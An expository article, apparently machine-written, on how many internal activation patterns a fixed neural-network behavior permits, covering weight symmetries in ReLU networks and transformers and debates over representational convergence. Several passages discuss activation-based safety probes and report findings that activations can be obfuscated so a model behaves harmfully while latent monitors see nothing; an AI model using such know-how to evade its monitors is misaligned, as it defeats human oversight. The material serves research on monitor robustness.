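# How Much Representational Freedom a Fixed Behavior Leaves Inside a Neural Network

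## What it means for behavior to be fixed and the inside to vary

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that turns an input such as an image or text into an output such as a label or a prediction of the next word. It computes many intermediate numbers along the way, and two networks can give the same output for every input while computing different intermediate numbers. Representational freedom is the range of internal states compatible with a given behavior.

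How much a network's internal states can vary without changing its behavior matters to anyone who looks inside the network to find out what it is doing. Researchers compare the internal states of artificial networks, and of brains, hoping to infer function from them. More recently, AI developers have begun to run safety checks on the internal states of language models. These checks rely on a stable link between a model's behavior and its internal states, and representational freedom measures how loose that link can be.

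### Layers, activations and representations

*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of ways to compare networks, describes a layered network as a series of functions, called layers, applied one after another. Each layer consists of units, and each unit produces one number, its activation, for a given input. A layer with D units therefore produces a vector of D activations for each input. Stacking these vectors as rows for N inputs gives an N × D table, which is the layer's representation of those inputs.

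For most purposes, one can split the network at a single hidden layer, meaning a layer between input and output. If h(x) is the activations at that layer and g is the function computed by everything after that layer, then the network's behavior is f(x) = g(h(x)). The question is how much h can change while f stays fixed, if g is free to change too.

Current language models are transformers, which process text as tokens (words or pieces of words). For every token, a transformer keeps a running vector, the residual stream, that each block of layers reads from and adds to. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, record this vector as it enters each block, so each token yields one activation vector per block.

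### One unit, rescaled

The simplest case of representational freedom needs only one unit. A typical unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the result through a nonlinear function. One such function, ReLU, returns its input when that input is positive and zero otherwise.

Suppose a ReLU unit has incoming weights 2 and −1, a bias of 0.5, and an outgoing weight of 4. On the input (1, 1), its activation is 1.5 and it contributes 6 to the next layer. If we multiply the incoming weights and bias by 10 and divide the outgoing weight by 10, the activation becomes 15, but the contribution is still 6. On inputs where the activation was zero, it stays zero. The rescaling therefore makes every nonzero activation of the unit ten times larger without changing the network's output on any input.

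This works because ReLU(αz) = αReLU(z) for any positive α. Every hidden unit in a ReLU network has such a scale, and the function does not determine its value. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) calls the set of all networks reachable by these rescalings a "scale orbit", and every network in it computes the same function.

Rescaling a network's hidden units can defeat a tool that depends on the size of activations. Asiaee (2026), in *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, took a small image classifier with 256 units in its last hidden layer, rescaled each unit by a random factor between 0.01 and 100, and adjusted the outgoing weights to keep the network's output the same. A common pruning method removes the units whose activations vary least. Asiaee used it to choose which half of the units to keep, before and after the rescaling. The overlap between the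 two halves (units in both, divided by units in either) was 0.346, close to the one third expected from two halves picked at random. A ranking that also accounted for the outgoing weights picked exactly the same half both times, so the first method failed because it measured the wrong quantity. Asiaee applied the scale factors by hand, and the experiment doesn't show that ordinary training produces such extreme ones.

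### Three meanings of "same behavior"

The rescaled network gives the same output as the original on every possible input. This is the strictest meaning of "same behavior", which we call equality everywhere. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) reserves the term "functional symmetry" for weight changes that meet this standard.

A weaker condition is equality on a dataset, where the outputs agree on a particular list of inputs and may differ on any others. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) illustrates this with a tiny linear network and a single training example. One of the network's weights comes from an input that the example doesn't use. That weight can take any value without changing the hidden activation on the training example, but on other inputs the activation can be anything.

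In larger networks, the freedom can extend to activations on the dataset itself. Suppose the last hidden layer's activation vectors for the dataset's inputs are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. This requires at least as many units as inputs. For any choice of outputs, there is then a linear output layer that maps these vectors to them, so requiring the same outputs on the dataset puts almost no constraint on the hidden layer.

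Near-equality is a weaker condition still, requiring only that the outputs be close or that the top label (the most probable one) agree. Measures of it in the survey by Klabunde and colleagues include the distance between two sets of output probabilities, the share of inputs on which two classifiers pick different labels, and the difference in accuracy. Accuracy is by far the loosest. Two classifiers that are each right 90% of the time can make their errors on entirely different inputs, and they then disagree on 20% of all inputs despite having equal accuracy.

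The set of allowed representations grows as the condition loosens. Networks that give the same outputs on every input also do so on any dataset, and networks that match exactly on a dataset also match approximately and share the same top labels on it. A looser condition therefore allows every network that a stricter one allows, plus others that the stricter one excludes.

Two networks with nearly equal output probabilities can have very different activations, even where exactly equal probabilities would rule this out. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) studies networks that compute the probability of a label from the inner product of two vectors, one for the input (the final layer's activations) and one for the label. If the vectors vary in enough directions, two such networks with exactly equal probabilities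 must have final activations that agree up to an invertible linear map. Nielsen and colleagues constructed pairs of networks whose activations cluster by label, but with the clusters arranged differently, and lengthened the label vectors step by step. As they did so, both networks came to put nearly all their probability on the same label, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their outputs, which is zero for identical probabilities, fell from 0.8866 to 0.0001. The similarity between their activations, on a scale where 1 means a perfect linear match, never rose above 0.001.

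Because these pairs are constructed, they show which internal differences near-equal behavior permits, and training may not produce all of them. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) gives a small trained example. Two networks trained on the same task, in which an ellipse separates the classes, both reached about 99% accuracy, but the lines where their hidden units switch on were in visibly different places. However, the comparison paired units by their position in the layer, so some of the difference may come from the same units appearing in a different order.

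Nobody can run a large model on every input, so researchers can usually measure only whether two models give nearly equal outputs on a finite test set. A developer who reports that an updated model "behaves as before" has normally shown only this. Klabunde and colleagues add that high agreement may only mean that the test inputs were easy, and that unusual inputs tend to bring out larger differences.

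### Freedom across networks and freedom across inputs

All of these comparisons concern freedom across networks, in which two networks with different weights compute the same function but have different activations. There is also freedom across inputs, in which the weights are fixed but activations vary because one network can produce the same kind of output from many different inputs. For example, a chatbot may decline a thousand differently worded requests with the same sentence, while each request produces its own activations.

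In a language model, many different internal states can lead to the same most probable next token. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that two different prompts to a standard transformer almost surely (with probability one over the random starting weights) produce different activation vectors at the last token, the vector from which the model predicts the next one. The proof covers smooth activation functions and any finite number of ordinary training steps. They also searched 100,000 prompts, with about 5 billion pairwise comparisons in each search, and found no two with the same vector. GPT-2, which they tested, has a vocabulary of roughly 50,000 tokens, so many of those 100,000 distinct internal states must share a most probable next token.

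Different prompts can give the same kind of output, but "the same output" would be too strong. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches how the proof extends from activations to output probabilities, so different prompts almost surely give different probabilities even when the most likely word is the same. Different activations can still be very close. In Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair of prompts had activations only 0.001 apart in the first layer, compared with 0.620 in the last. These distances alone don't establish whether a tool that reads activations would detect the differences.

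Rewording a request to a fixed model explores freedom across inputs, while retraining and fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) explore freedom across networks. Much of the published evidence concerns only one of these two freedoms, and it is easy to misapply a result to the other. A theorem about weights that compute the same function has no bearing on what a user can achieve by rewording a request to a fixed model. A reworded request that gets past a safety check is little evidence about whether retraining the model would have broken the check.

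### Ways to state the size

Some function-preserving changes are discrete and can be counted. Reordering a layer's units, along with their weights, does not change the output, and ten units have 3,628,800 orderings. Other changes are continuous and are measured by dimension, the number of independent directions in which the weights can move. Rescaling gives one dimension per hidden ReLU unit, so 256 for a layer like the one in Asiaee's experiment. Both figures describe sets of weights, but some function-preserving changes to the weights leave a given layer's activations unchanged. Dimension also does not measure how far trained networks vary along the available directions.

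The alternative is to train many networks to the same behavior, compute a similarity score for each pair's activations, and report the spread. Every score ignores some differences by design, so the same pair of networks can look identical under one score and different under another. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) ignores any invertible linear change, so it gives a layer and its rescaled copy a perfect 1. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) ignores rotations and a uniform change of scale, but its score changes when one unit grows tenfold and its neighbors do not. Klabunde and colleagues also relay the objection that a score that ignores all invertible linear changes treats every pair of full-rank representations as equivalent once a layer has more units than there are inputs.

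### Readers, and why the question has become practical

A reader is any tool that takes activations as input and outputs what they encode. A fixed reader stays the same when the network changes, while a refitted reader is retrained on the changed network.

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on activations to detect a property, such as whether a request is harmful. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold.

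A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, drawn from a large learned set. Researchers try to infer what a feature represents from the inputs that activate it.

Researchers first used probes to find out what information they could extract linearly from a frozen model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how probes then became safety monitors for high-stakes conversations or deceptive intent, and lists SAEs among the components of recent probe designs. Probes are attractive as monitors because they take less compute than text-based monitors. A probe reuses activations that the monitored model has already computed, while a text-based monitor needs a second language model to process all of that model's input and output.

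Alfano and colleagues built a probe to detect people who use a language model for cyberattacks. It is more complex than a linear probe because it combines several layers and carries memory from one token to the next, but at about 350,000 parameters it is still far smaller than the model it monitors. With the alarm threshold set to flag at most 5% of harmless validation conversations, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages in the test data, compared with 72.7% for a text-based monitor. Running the probe on one additional graphics processor slowed the model's output by 0.6%.

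Alfano and colleagues trained that probe on the activations of one frozen model, so the 93.1% was measured for that probe on those weights. A much cruder probe might raise an alarm whenever the ReLU unit from the earlier example goes above 10. Before the rescaling, the unit's activation is 1.5 and there is no alarm. Afterwards the activation is 15 and the probe raises one, even though the network's input and output are the same. Refitting the probe would fix this by making the threshold ten times higher, but someone has to know that the activations have changed, and tests of the model's behavior would not reveal that.

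## Three views on how far behavior settles the representation

Researchers disagree about whether networks with the same behavior develop different activations in practice, and how worrying the failed probe is depends on the answer. On the convergence view, networks that perform well end up with largely the same representations. On the malleability view, behavior barely constrains a network's representations. On the conditional freedom view, many representations are compatible with the behavior, but most are inefficient to use or training can't reach them.

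### Convergence: good networks end up alike

Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, describe two extreme possible outcomes of training. In the "snowflakes" scenario, networks that differ in their random starting weights, architecture or training objective learn incompatible representations, even if they perform equally well. In the "Anna Karenina" scenario, named after Tolstoy's remark that all happy families are alike, all successful networks learn roughly the same representations. If so, the first layers of one successful network should work inside another with little loss of performance. A better network should also have better versions of the same features, such as sharper detectors of curves in images, so its first layers should improve a weaker network.

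Bansal and colleagues favor the Anna Karenina scenario. They conjecture that stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error on a small random batch of examples, almost always arrives at settings with essentially the same representations. They base this on experiments with image classifiers. But they grant that a large network has exponentially many weight settings that fit the training data perfectly, even if reorderings of units count as one setting. Each could reach its decisions in its own way, for instance by memorizing a particular training set.

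Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) make the bolder claim, in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, that networks trained on different kinds of data, with different objectives, are converging on one representation, a statistical model of the reality behind the data. A photograph and its caption are two records of the same event, much as the shadows in Plato's cave are traces of objects the prisoners never see.

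Huh and colleagues give three reasons. The first is that every additional task rules out some representations. A layer used only to tell cats from dogs can discard the color of the sky, but not if it is also used to predict the weather. Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins had already argued that hard goals have fewer solutions than easy ones, and named this the contravariance principle. The second reason is that if one representation is best for a given objective, larger networks are more likely to find it, while small networks may be unable to express it and may settle on different approximations. The third is that training is biased toward simple solutions, partly through explicit penalties such as weight decay, which shrinks the weights. Huh and colleagues concede that a billion-parameter network could detect dogs in its own needlessly complicated way, but they argue that the bias toward simplicity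 grows with the size of the network.

Only the appeal to simplicity bears directly on representational freedom. Adding tasks or capacity narrows the range of behaviors a good network can have, and adding tasks also forces its layers to carry more information. But even when the behavior is fixed, a layer can arrange that information in many ways, because later layers can undo any invertible rearrangement.

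Huh and colleagues also prove convergence mathematically for an idealized world, a sequence of discrete events that each kind of sensor records losslessly in its own format. A network learns to distinguish pairs of observations that occurred close together in time from pairs drawn at random. In the best solution, the inner product of two activation vectors equals, up to a constant, the pointwise mutual information of the two events, which is the logarithm of the ratio between how often they occur together and how often they would by chance. For events that occur together four times as often as chance, it is the natural log of 4, or about 1.39. These frequencies do not depend on the format, so a network trained on images and one trained on text learn the same inner products.

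Even here the activations can still rotate, since rotation leaves inner products unchanged. Real sensors also lose information. Huh and colleagues note that a picture cannot easily convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". They therefore expect networks to align only as far as their inputs share information, and they exempt networks built for one narrow purpose from this expectation.

Some critics accept that representations align but question what they align with. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects that a probability distribution over world events is not itself a representation, so representations can't converge to it. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, separate a modest reading, in which networks converge on a shared statistical model of their data, from a strong one, in which they recover the structure of reality. They argue that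 matching similarities cannot support the strong reading because they don't settle what any internal state stands for. A state that is active for dogs and also for horses in bad light could stand for dogs, with occasional errors, or for "dog or badly lit horse", and the similarities would be the same either way. This objection does not affect the modest reading, which is the one that matters for representational freedom.

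### Malleability: behavior leaves the inside nearly free

The case for malleability starts from the fact that a large network can have many more weights than its function requires, and the surplus can change the activations without affecting the output. Suppose a layer has two units, and its activations are (1, 0) for one input and (0, 1) for another. Their inner product is 0, so the layer represents the two inputs as unrelated. Adding a third unit whose activation is 3 for both inputs, and whose outgoing weights are all zero, changes the activations to (1, 0, 3) and (0, 1, 3). Their inner product is now 9 and their cosine similarity is 0.9, so the layer represents the inputs as very similar, but the network's output is the same.

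Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, generalize this argument. They show that in networks with one hidden layer, a broad class of function-preserving changes affects the activations only by adding, duplicating or rescaling units, or by reversing one of these steps. The similarity matrix splits into an essential part, from features needed to compute the function, and an auxiliary part, from features that are not needed. In one of their examples, networks that compute exactly the same function have nearly uncorrelated similarity matrices. Wider networks have more room for the auxiliary part, so if surplus width were all that mattered, scale would work against the convergence that Huh and colleagues expect in large networks.

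*Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) links this freedom to multiple realizability, the idea in philosophy of mind that one mental state can have many physical implementations. Recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step, can produce the same outputs on the training data with different internal activity. The paper concludes that anyone who models a brain circuit with such a network needs to map the whole space of solutions that training produces.

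Bailey and colleagues (2024), in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, conclude that a language model can often behave harmfully while its activations look harmless to a latent monitor, a safety check that raises an alarm based on activations. They call activations "highly malleable" because an attacker can reshape them in many ways while the behavior persists. If no single pattern of activations is necessary for a behavior, a monitor that detects every pattern seen so far may still miss a new one.

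Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, focus more on how well a network organizes its activations than on how far those activations can move. They reject "representational optimism", the belief that good representations develop on their own as models grow and perform better. They hypothesize that ordinary training tends to produce "fractured entangled representations". A representation is fractured if the network has separate mechanisms for what should be one concept, and entangled if mechanisms that should be independent interfere with each other. A model would have both faults if it counted bricks and apples with different mechanisms and the kind of object affected its count.

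Kumar and colleagues compare such a network to spaghetti code, full of duplication and special cases, that still produces the right output. Once a network gives the right answer to every test, its behavior no longer reveals the disorder. They expect the damage to appear when the network has to generalize from sparse data or learn something new. Their main example is two small networks that draw the same picture but have very different internals. One objection is that the disorder might disappear if the activations were viewed along different axes. They reply that the disordered network contains many fine-grained patterns that look nothing like the picture, and that signs of disorder persisted in tests that did not depend on the choice of axes.

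The hypothesis is compatible with convergence. If ordinary training tends to fracture representations, ordinarily trained networks might all be fractured in the same way. A high similarity score between two networks would then not be evidence that their shared representation is good.

### Conditional freedom: most of the set is costly or out of reach

Defenders of conditional freedom accept the argument from surplus parameters and ask what a network loses by using the surplus. Braun and colleagues give an exact answer for linear networks with one hidden layer. They find that requiring a network to tolerate noise restricts its representations differently depending on where the noise is. Requiring tolerance to input noise or low error on new data does not force the representation to reflect the task, because both depend only on the function from input to output, which many representations share.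 The effect of noise in the weights also depends on how the network divides the computation between its layers.

The ReLU unit from the earlier example has an activation of 1.5 on the input (1, 1) and an outgoing weight of 4. Suppose its two incoming weights, its bias and its outgoing weight each have a small, independent random error with the same variance. The activation multiplies the error in the outgoing weight, and the outgoing weight multiplies each of the other three errors. The variance of the unit's contribution is then approximately 1.5² + 3 × 4² = 50.25 times the variance of one error. After the tenfold rescaling, it is 15² + 3 × 0.4² = 225.48 times. Every scale factor gives the same function, but the noise has the least effect on this input at a scale factor of about 2.15, where the multiple is about 20.8.

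In Braun and colleagues' linear networks, requiring the best tolerance to weight noise fixes the entire similarity matrix, so the activations can only rotate or reflect. Braun and colleagues suggest that a need for such tolerance could explain why brains and artificial networks often have similar representations, but they caution that this would be a bias of particular systems and not a general principle.

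Theiss and colleagues obtain a related result for nonlinear networks. Under certain conditions, choosing the weights with the smallest norm (roughly, their overall size) leaves only one possible similarity matrix, in which each feature counts according to how much it contributes to the function. The idle third unit in the earlier example would disappear, because its parameters add to the norm but contribute nothing to the output.

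Task difficulty can also restrict the choice. In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) turn the contravariance principle into theorems about two networks that solve the same task. They call two layers weakly aligned if a linear map plus a constant shift takes one to the other, and strongly aligned if their individual units match up to reordering and rescaling. They measure a task's difficulty by the smallest number of units whose nonlinearity a layer must use to solve it. Under some technical assumptions, if two networks are weakly aligned at two adjacent layers, at least that many units must match in the earlier layer. For example, if a task requires 900 of a layer's 1,000 units, at most 100 can fail to match.

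Another of their theorems applies to minimal networks, meaning those without redundant units. If two such networks are weakly aligned at the final layer, they are strongly aligned at the layers before it, except for a set of weight settings with probability zero. Yamins and Nayebi say that two assumptions still need testing: that real networks are minimal, and that training does not steer them toward the exceptional settings. The surplus-parameter argument directly challenges minimality. They answer that a network can have many redundant weights and still use most of the units in a given layer. They also note that larger language models keep improving, which suggests that these models use the added capacity.

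Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, argue that SGD can select which representation a network learns. They study deep linear networks placed between fixed invertible layers. Almost all weight settings that minimize the training loss give misaligned representations. But SGD takes steps of finite size on random batches, which has roughly the same effect as adding a penalty on large gradients. Ziyin and Chuang prove that the minimal-loss settings with the smallest penalty give perfectly aligned representations. In any two such networks, every hidden layer of one matches every hidden layer of the other up to rotation and scale, even if the networks received differently transformed inputs. The proof does not establish that SGD always reaches these settings.

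This mechanism differs from the three that Huh and colleagues proposed. All the candidate settings compute the same function with the same capacity, so neither capacity nor the simplicity of the function can explain the choice among them. Ziyin and Chuang list six ways to break the alignment, including weight decay, which Huh and colleagues cite as a pressure toward convergence. With weight decay, the hidden layers retain traces of the transformation applied to each network's inputs. This is consistent with Braun and Theiss's minimum-norm results, because those compare networks on the same inputs.

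Networks can still reach other solutions even when training strongly favors one. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes how recurrent networks trained on the same neuroscience task can collapse onto effectively one minimal solution, and explores ways to train them to find others. An attacker may also accept some loss of performance to get unusual activations. Bailey and colleagues found that disguising a model's activations made it worse at writing database queries, a complex task.

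### Where the views talk past each other

Some of the disagreement comes from looking at different layers. Bansal and colleagues find that early layers are similar across many ways of training, while later layers depend more on the details of training. For transformers, Yamins and Nayebi match individual units inside the blocks but establish only weak alignment in the residual stream. Two transformers could therefore satisfy their theorems and still differ in the residual stream by a linear map, which is enough to make a probe fitted to one fail on the other. The cyber-misuse probe of Alfano and colleagues takes its input from the residual stream.

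The views also rely on different notions of sameness, and each notion ignores different changes.

| Two layers count as the same if | Changes this ignores | Used by |
|---|---|---|
| their similarity matrices match | rotations and reflections | Braun and colleagues, Theiss and colleagues; also Ziyin and Chuang, who allow a change of overall scale |
| each input has the same nearest neighbors in both | any change that preserves the neighbors | Huh and colleagues, in their measurements |
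| a linear map plus a shift takes one to the other | invertible linear changes and shifts | Yamins and Nayebi (weak alignment) |
| their individual units match | reordering, rescaling and duplicate units | Yamins and Nayebi (strong alignment) |
| one can replace the other through a small trained map | anything the receiving network does not need | Bansal and colleagues |

Some of these notions are mathematically connected. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (Insulla, Huang and Rosasco, 2025) shows that similarity between two layers' tables of inner products can limit the error from stitching the two networks together, provided the output of the later layers does not change too sharply with their input. Low similarity does not always prevent accurate stitching, however. Bansal and colleagues point out that adding 1,000 random, useless coordinates to a layer lowers its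 CKA score, but a stitching map can still discard them. Kumar and colleagues' claim doesn't fit in the table because they judge how a single network organizes its concepts.

Finally, the views concern different sets of networks. The surplus-parameter argument is about networks that could exist, while Bansal and colleagues' conjecture is about networks that ordinary training produces. Both can be true, as they are in Ziyin and Chuang's model. Bailey and colleagues study what an attacker can find by deliberate search, which may be rare in ordinary training. Some of their evidence also comes from jailbreaks, inputs designed to make a model do what its training taught it to refuse. Jailbreaks don't change the weights, so they rely on how representations can vary across inputs to the same network, while the convergence claims are about how representations vary between networks.

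### The cruxes

Five questions account for most of the remaining disagreement.

- How large is the exact set? If the only changes that preserve a function everywhere are a few known kinds, such as reordering, rescaling and adding idle units, researchers might be able to correct for them before comparing networks or applying a reader. Unknown kinds of change would make any such correction incomplete.

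- What does near-equality permit? The pairs that Nielsen and colleagues constructed show that it can permit almost unrelated activations, but whether training produces such pairs is a separate question.

- What do similarity scores and stitches show? The empirical case for convergence rests largely on them. Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that part of the apparent convergence is an artifact of model size. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) adds that the reported link between performance and similarity is limited to the nearest-neighbor score.

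- What does training do? Conditional freedom depends on pressures such as weight noise, small norms and gradient penalties being strong in real networks. It also matters whether their effects survive fine-tuning, or an attacker who optimizes against them.

- What does a reader need? A fixed linear probe needs the property it detects to stay in the same direction, with the same threshold. A refitted probe needs only that some linear classifier can still detect the property, so it can tolerate any invertible linear change. A latent monitor that faces an attacker needs something stronger: that the attacker has no affordable way to produce the harmful behavior without also producing activations that raise the alarm.

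## How many weight settings compute the same function, and which of them change the activations

Most known exact symmetries work like the rescaled ReLU unit. One set of weights changes, and another set changes to cancel the effect before it reaches the output. They differ in how many such changes they allow and in how those changes affect the activations in between.

### Reordering and rescaling units

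Write a layer's input as a row vector x, its activations as h = σ(xA + b), and what it passes on as hB, where σ is a nonlinear function that acts on each unit separately. Now take an invertible matrix M and replace A, b and B with AM, bM and M⁻¹B. If σ(zM) = σ(z)M for every z, then

σ(xAM + bM)M⁻¹B = σ(xA + b)MM⁻¹B = hB.

The output is the same, but the activations are now hM instead of h.

The nonlinearity σ determines which matrices M qualify. A matrix that only reorders the units always does, because σ treats every unit alike. With ReLU, M can also multiply each unit by its own positive number. With tanh, M can flip the sign of any unit, as Zhao and colleagues note in their survey, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). If the layer has no nonlinearity, any invertible M works, so linear networks have much more freedom.

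The language model GPT-2 uses GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, in its feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues point out in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) that a GELU layer allows only reordering of its units. The rescaling that defeated the pruning method in Asiaee's experiment therefore has no exact counterpart in GPT-2's feed-forward units.

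### Changes of basis inside attention heads

Attention, the other main part of a transformer, moves information between tokens. It has continuous symmetries whatever the feed-forward layers use. Each attention layer contains several heads. A head multiplies each token's vector x by three matrices to get a query xW_Q, a key xW_K and a value xW_V. It then scores pairs of tokens by taking the inner product of one token's query with the other's key. The softmax function turns each token's scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The head averages the values using these weights, and a fourth matrix, W_O, maps the average back to the residual stream.

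Suppose we replace W_Q with W_Q M and W_K with W_K(M⁻¹)ᵀ, where ᵀ swaps a matrix's rows and columns. The score between tokens m and n becomes

x_m W_Q M M⁻¹ W_Kᵀ x_nᵀ = x_m W_Q W_Kᵀ x_nᵀ,

which is the original score. For example, the query (1, 2) and the key (3, 1) have an inner product of 5. One choice of M turns them into (1, 3) and (2, 1), whose inner product is also 5. The values have a freedom of their own. Replacing W_V with W_V N and W_O with N⁻¹W_O, for any invertible N, changes the values but not what the head writes to the residual stream, because W_V N N⁻¹ W_O = W_V W_O. Reordering the heads changes nothing either, since the layer adds up their outputs.

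In GPT-2 small, queries, keys and values have 64 coordinates each, so M and N each have 64² = 4,096 free entries. With 12 layers of 12 heads, that gives

12 × 12 × 2 × 64² = 1,179,648

continuous dimensions, or about 1% of the model's 124 million parameters. GPT-2's bias terms add a few more. The key bias adds the same number to all of a token's scores, and softmax ignores a shift common to all scores. All 9,216 key biases can therefore take any value without affecting the output.

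Many current language models use rotary position encoding to represent word order, and this removes most of the query-key freedom. It divides a head's 64 query and key coordinates into 32 pairs and rotates each pair by an angle that depends on the token's position. The score becomes x_m W_Q R W_Kᵀ x_nᵀ, where the rotation R depends on the distance between the two tokens. Because R is now between M and M⁻¹, they cancel only if MRM⁻¹ = R at every distance. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) shows that the matrices M that satisfy this condition are those that rotate and scale each pair separately. Each pair therefore has two free numbers, which gives 64 per head instead of 4,096. The value-output freedom is unaffected. A model with GPT-2 small's dimensions and rotary encoding would have 12 × 12 × (64 + 4,096) = 599,040 dimensions of query-key and value-output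 freedom, about half as many as before.

Separate training runs end up with different bases inside their attention heads. Tran and colleagues took small transformers, gave the first attention layer new random weights and retrained only that layer. They then interpolated between the weights of two such runs. If the runs have different bases, the mixed weights no longer cancel properly, and the loss rises along the way. Matching the heads of the two runs left 41% to 96% of this rise, depending on the dataset and the measure. Also aligning the bases inside the heads left 7% to 12%.

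### Rotating the residual stream

These changes to the heads don't affect the residual stream, but another symmetry changes every coordinate of it. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) proved that one can rotate the residual stream of transformers that use RMSNorm without changing their output. RMSNorm divides a vector by its length before the next block uses it.

Let Q be an orthogonal matrix, meaning a rotation or reflection, so that QQᵀ is the identity. Multiplying a vector by Q doesn't change its length, so RMSNorm(xQ) = RMSNorm(x)Q. Suppose we multiply every matrix that writes to the residual stream by Q on the right, and every matrix that reads from it by Qᵀ on the left. The residual stream changes from x to xQ, but each block still receives RMSNorm(xQ)QᵀW = RMSNorm(x)QQᵀW = RMSNorm(x)W. The final layer that predicts the next token undoes Q in the same way.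 In practice, RMSNorm often also multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale, which we must first absorb into the next matrix.

In two dimensions, suppose the residual stream holds (3, 4) and a unit reads it with weights (1, 2). RMSNorm with a gain of 1/√2 gives (0.6, 0.8), so the unit receives 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2. Rotating both the stream and the weights by 90 degrees changes them to (−4, 3) and (−2, 1). RMSNorm now gives (−0.8, 0.6), and the unit still receives 1.6 + 0.6 = 2.2. The first coordinate of the stream has changed from 3 to −4, but lengths and inner products are the same.

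Because each block adds its output to the same running vector, the whole network must use the same Q, so the freedom to choose Q does not grow with depth. If the vector has D coordinates, its rotations have D(D − 1)/2 dimensions. In GPT-2 small, where D is 768, that is 294,528 dimensions.

Ashkboos and colleagues used the symmetry to compress real models. They rotated the stream to align its coordinates with the directions in which it varied most, then deleted the coordinates that varied least. Removing up to 25% of the parameters of Llama-2 70B preserved 99% of its performance on tasks it had not been tuned for. The loss came from the deletion, because the rotation doesn't change the function the model computes.

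GPT-2 instead uses LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean of the coordinates. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this treats the direction in which all coordinates are equal differently from the others, so applying an arbitrary rotation before LayerNorm is no longer equivalent to applying it after. Ashkboos and colleagues solve this by moving the mean subtraction into neighboring matrices, which produces an equivalent model with RMSNorm.

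But subtracting the mean also creates a small freedom. In *Flat oceans*, Lanzillotta and Hofmann (2026) note that LayerNorm cancels any shift that is the same for all coordinates. Every GPT-2 block reads the residual stream through a LayerNorm, so any attention or feed-forward layer can add such a shift without affecting the output. The size of the shift can be set separately for each of the 768 inputs to an attention layer's output matrix, each of the 3,072 inputs to a feed-forward layer's output matrix, and the output bias in each layer. Over 12 layers, this gives 12 × (769 + 3,073) = 46,104 dimensions of freedom in the weights, all of which move the residual stream along a single direction.

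### What the attention theorem holds fixed

Wang and Wang (2026), in *Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures*, appear to provide a complete list of symmetries, which would let researchers correct for all of them before comparing two networks. They prove that the only symmetries of standard multi-head attention are changes of basis inside heads and reorderings of heads, provided that the weight matrices have full rank and the attention weights can vary enough from head to head. They count over 1.1 million redundant dimensions in a transformer with 110 million parameters. For the whole model, they combine the symmetry groups of the individual layers.

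That product cannot contain every function-preserving change to a whole transformer. It omits rotations of the residual stream, although the architectures Wang and Wang cover include Llama, which uses RMSNorm. It also omits reorderings of the feed-forward units. In a companion paper, *Gauge Fiber Bundle Geometry of Transformers* (2026), they state that their attention symmetries leave the feed-forward weights unchanged.

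The theorem covers a narrower case, where the function from an attention layer's input to its output is fixed. Rotating the residual stream changes both the layer's input and its output, so the layer computes a different function even though the function of the whole network stays the same.

An earlier theorem in *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (Tran, Vo and colleagues, 2025) states this condition explicitly. It concerns two attention layers that give the same output for every input sequence. Heads with different products W_Q W_Kᵀ cannot cancel one another, so each head in one layer must have a partner in the other with the same W_Q W_Kᵀ and the same W_V W_O. If these products have full rank, the only way to factor them differently is to insert an invertible matrix and its inverse between the factors. The proof needs the heads within a layer to have different W_Q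 W_Kᵀ, because two heads with the same one could shift part of their W_V W_O from one to the other without changing the layer's output.

Their paper omits further symmetries from ReLU scaling and normalization, and leaves finding the complete symmetry group of a transformer block as an open problem. Gated feed-forward layers, which some newer models use, add another symmetry. Ashkboos and colleagues describe these layers as multiplying the output of a nonlinear function by a second, purely linear signal. Multiplying a unit's linear signal by any nonzero number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the layer's output unchanged, so rescaling is possible even without ReLU.

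Wang and Wang also tested GPT-2 models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Weight changes from their list preserved the outputs to machine precision, while changes that broke its rules caused large errors. This confirms the symmetries on the list but cannot rule out others, because the test covered only selected changes. In 2026, Tran and colleagues still knew of no complete characterization of the symmetries across the layers of a deep model, so the known symmetries of transformers give only a lower bound on how many weight settings compute exactly the same function.

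### When the known symmetries are the whole story

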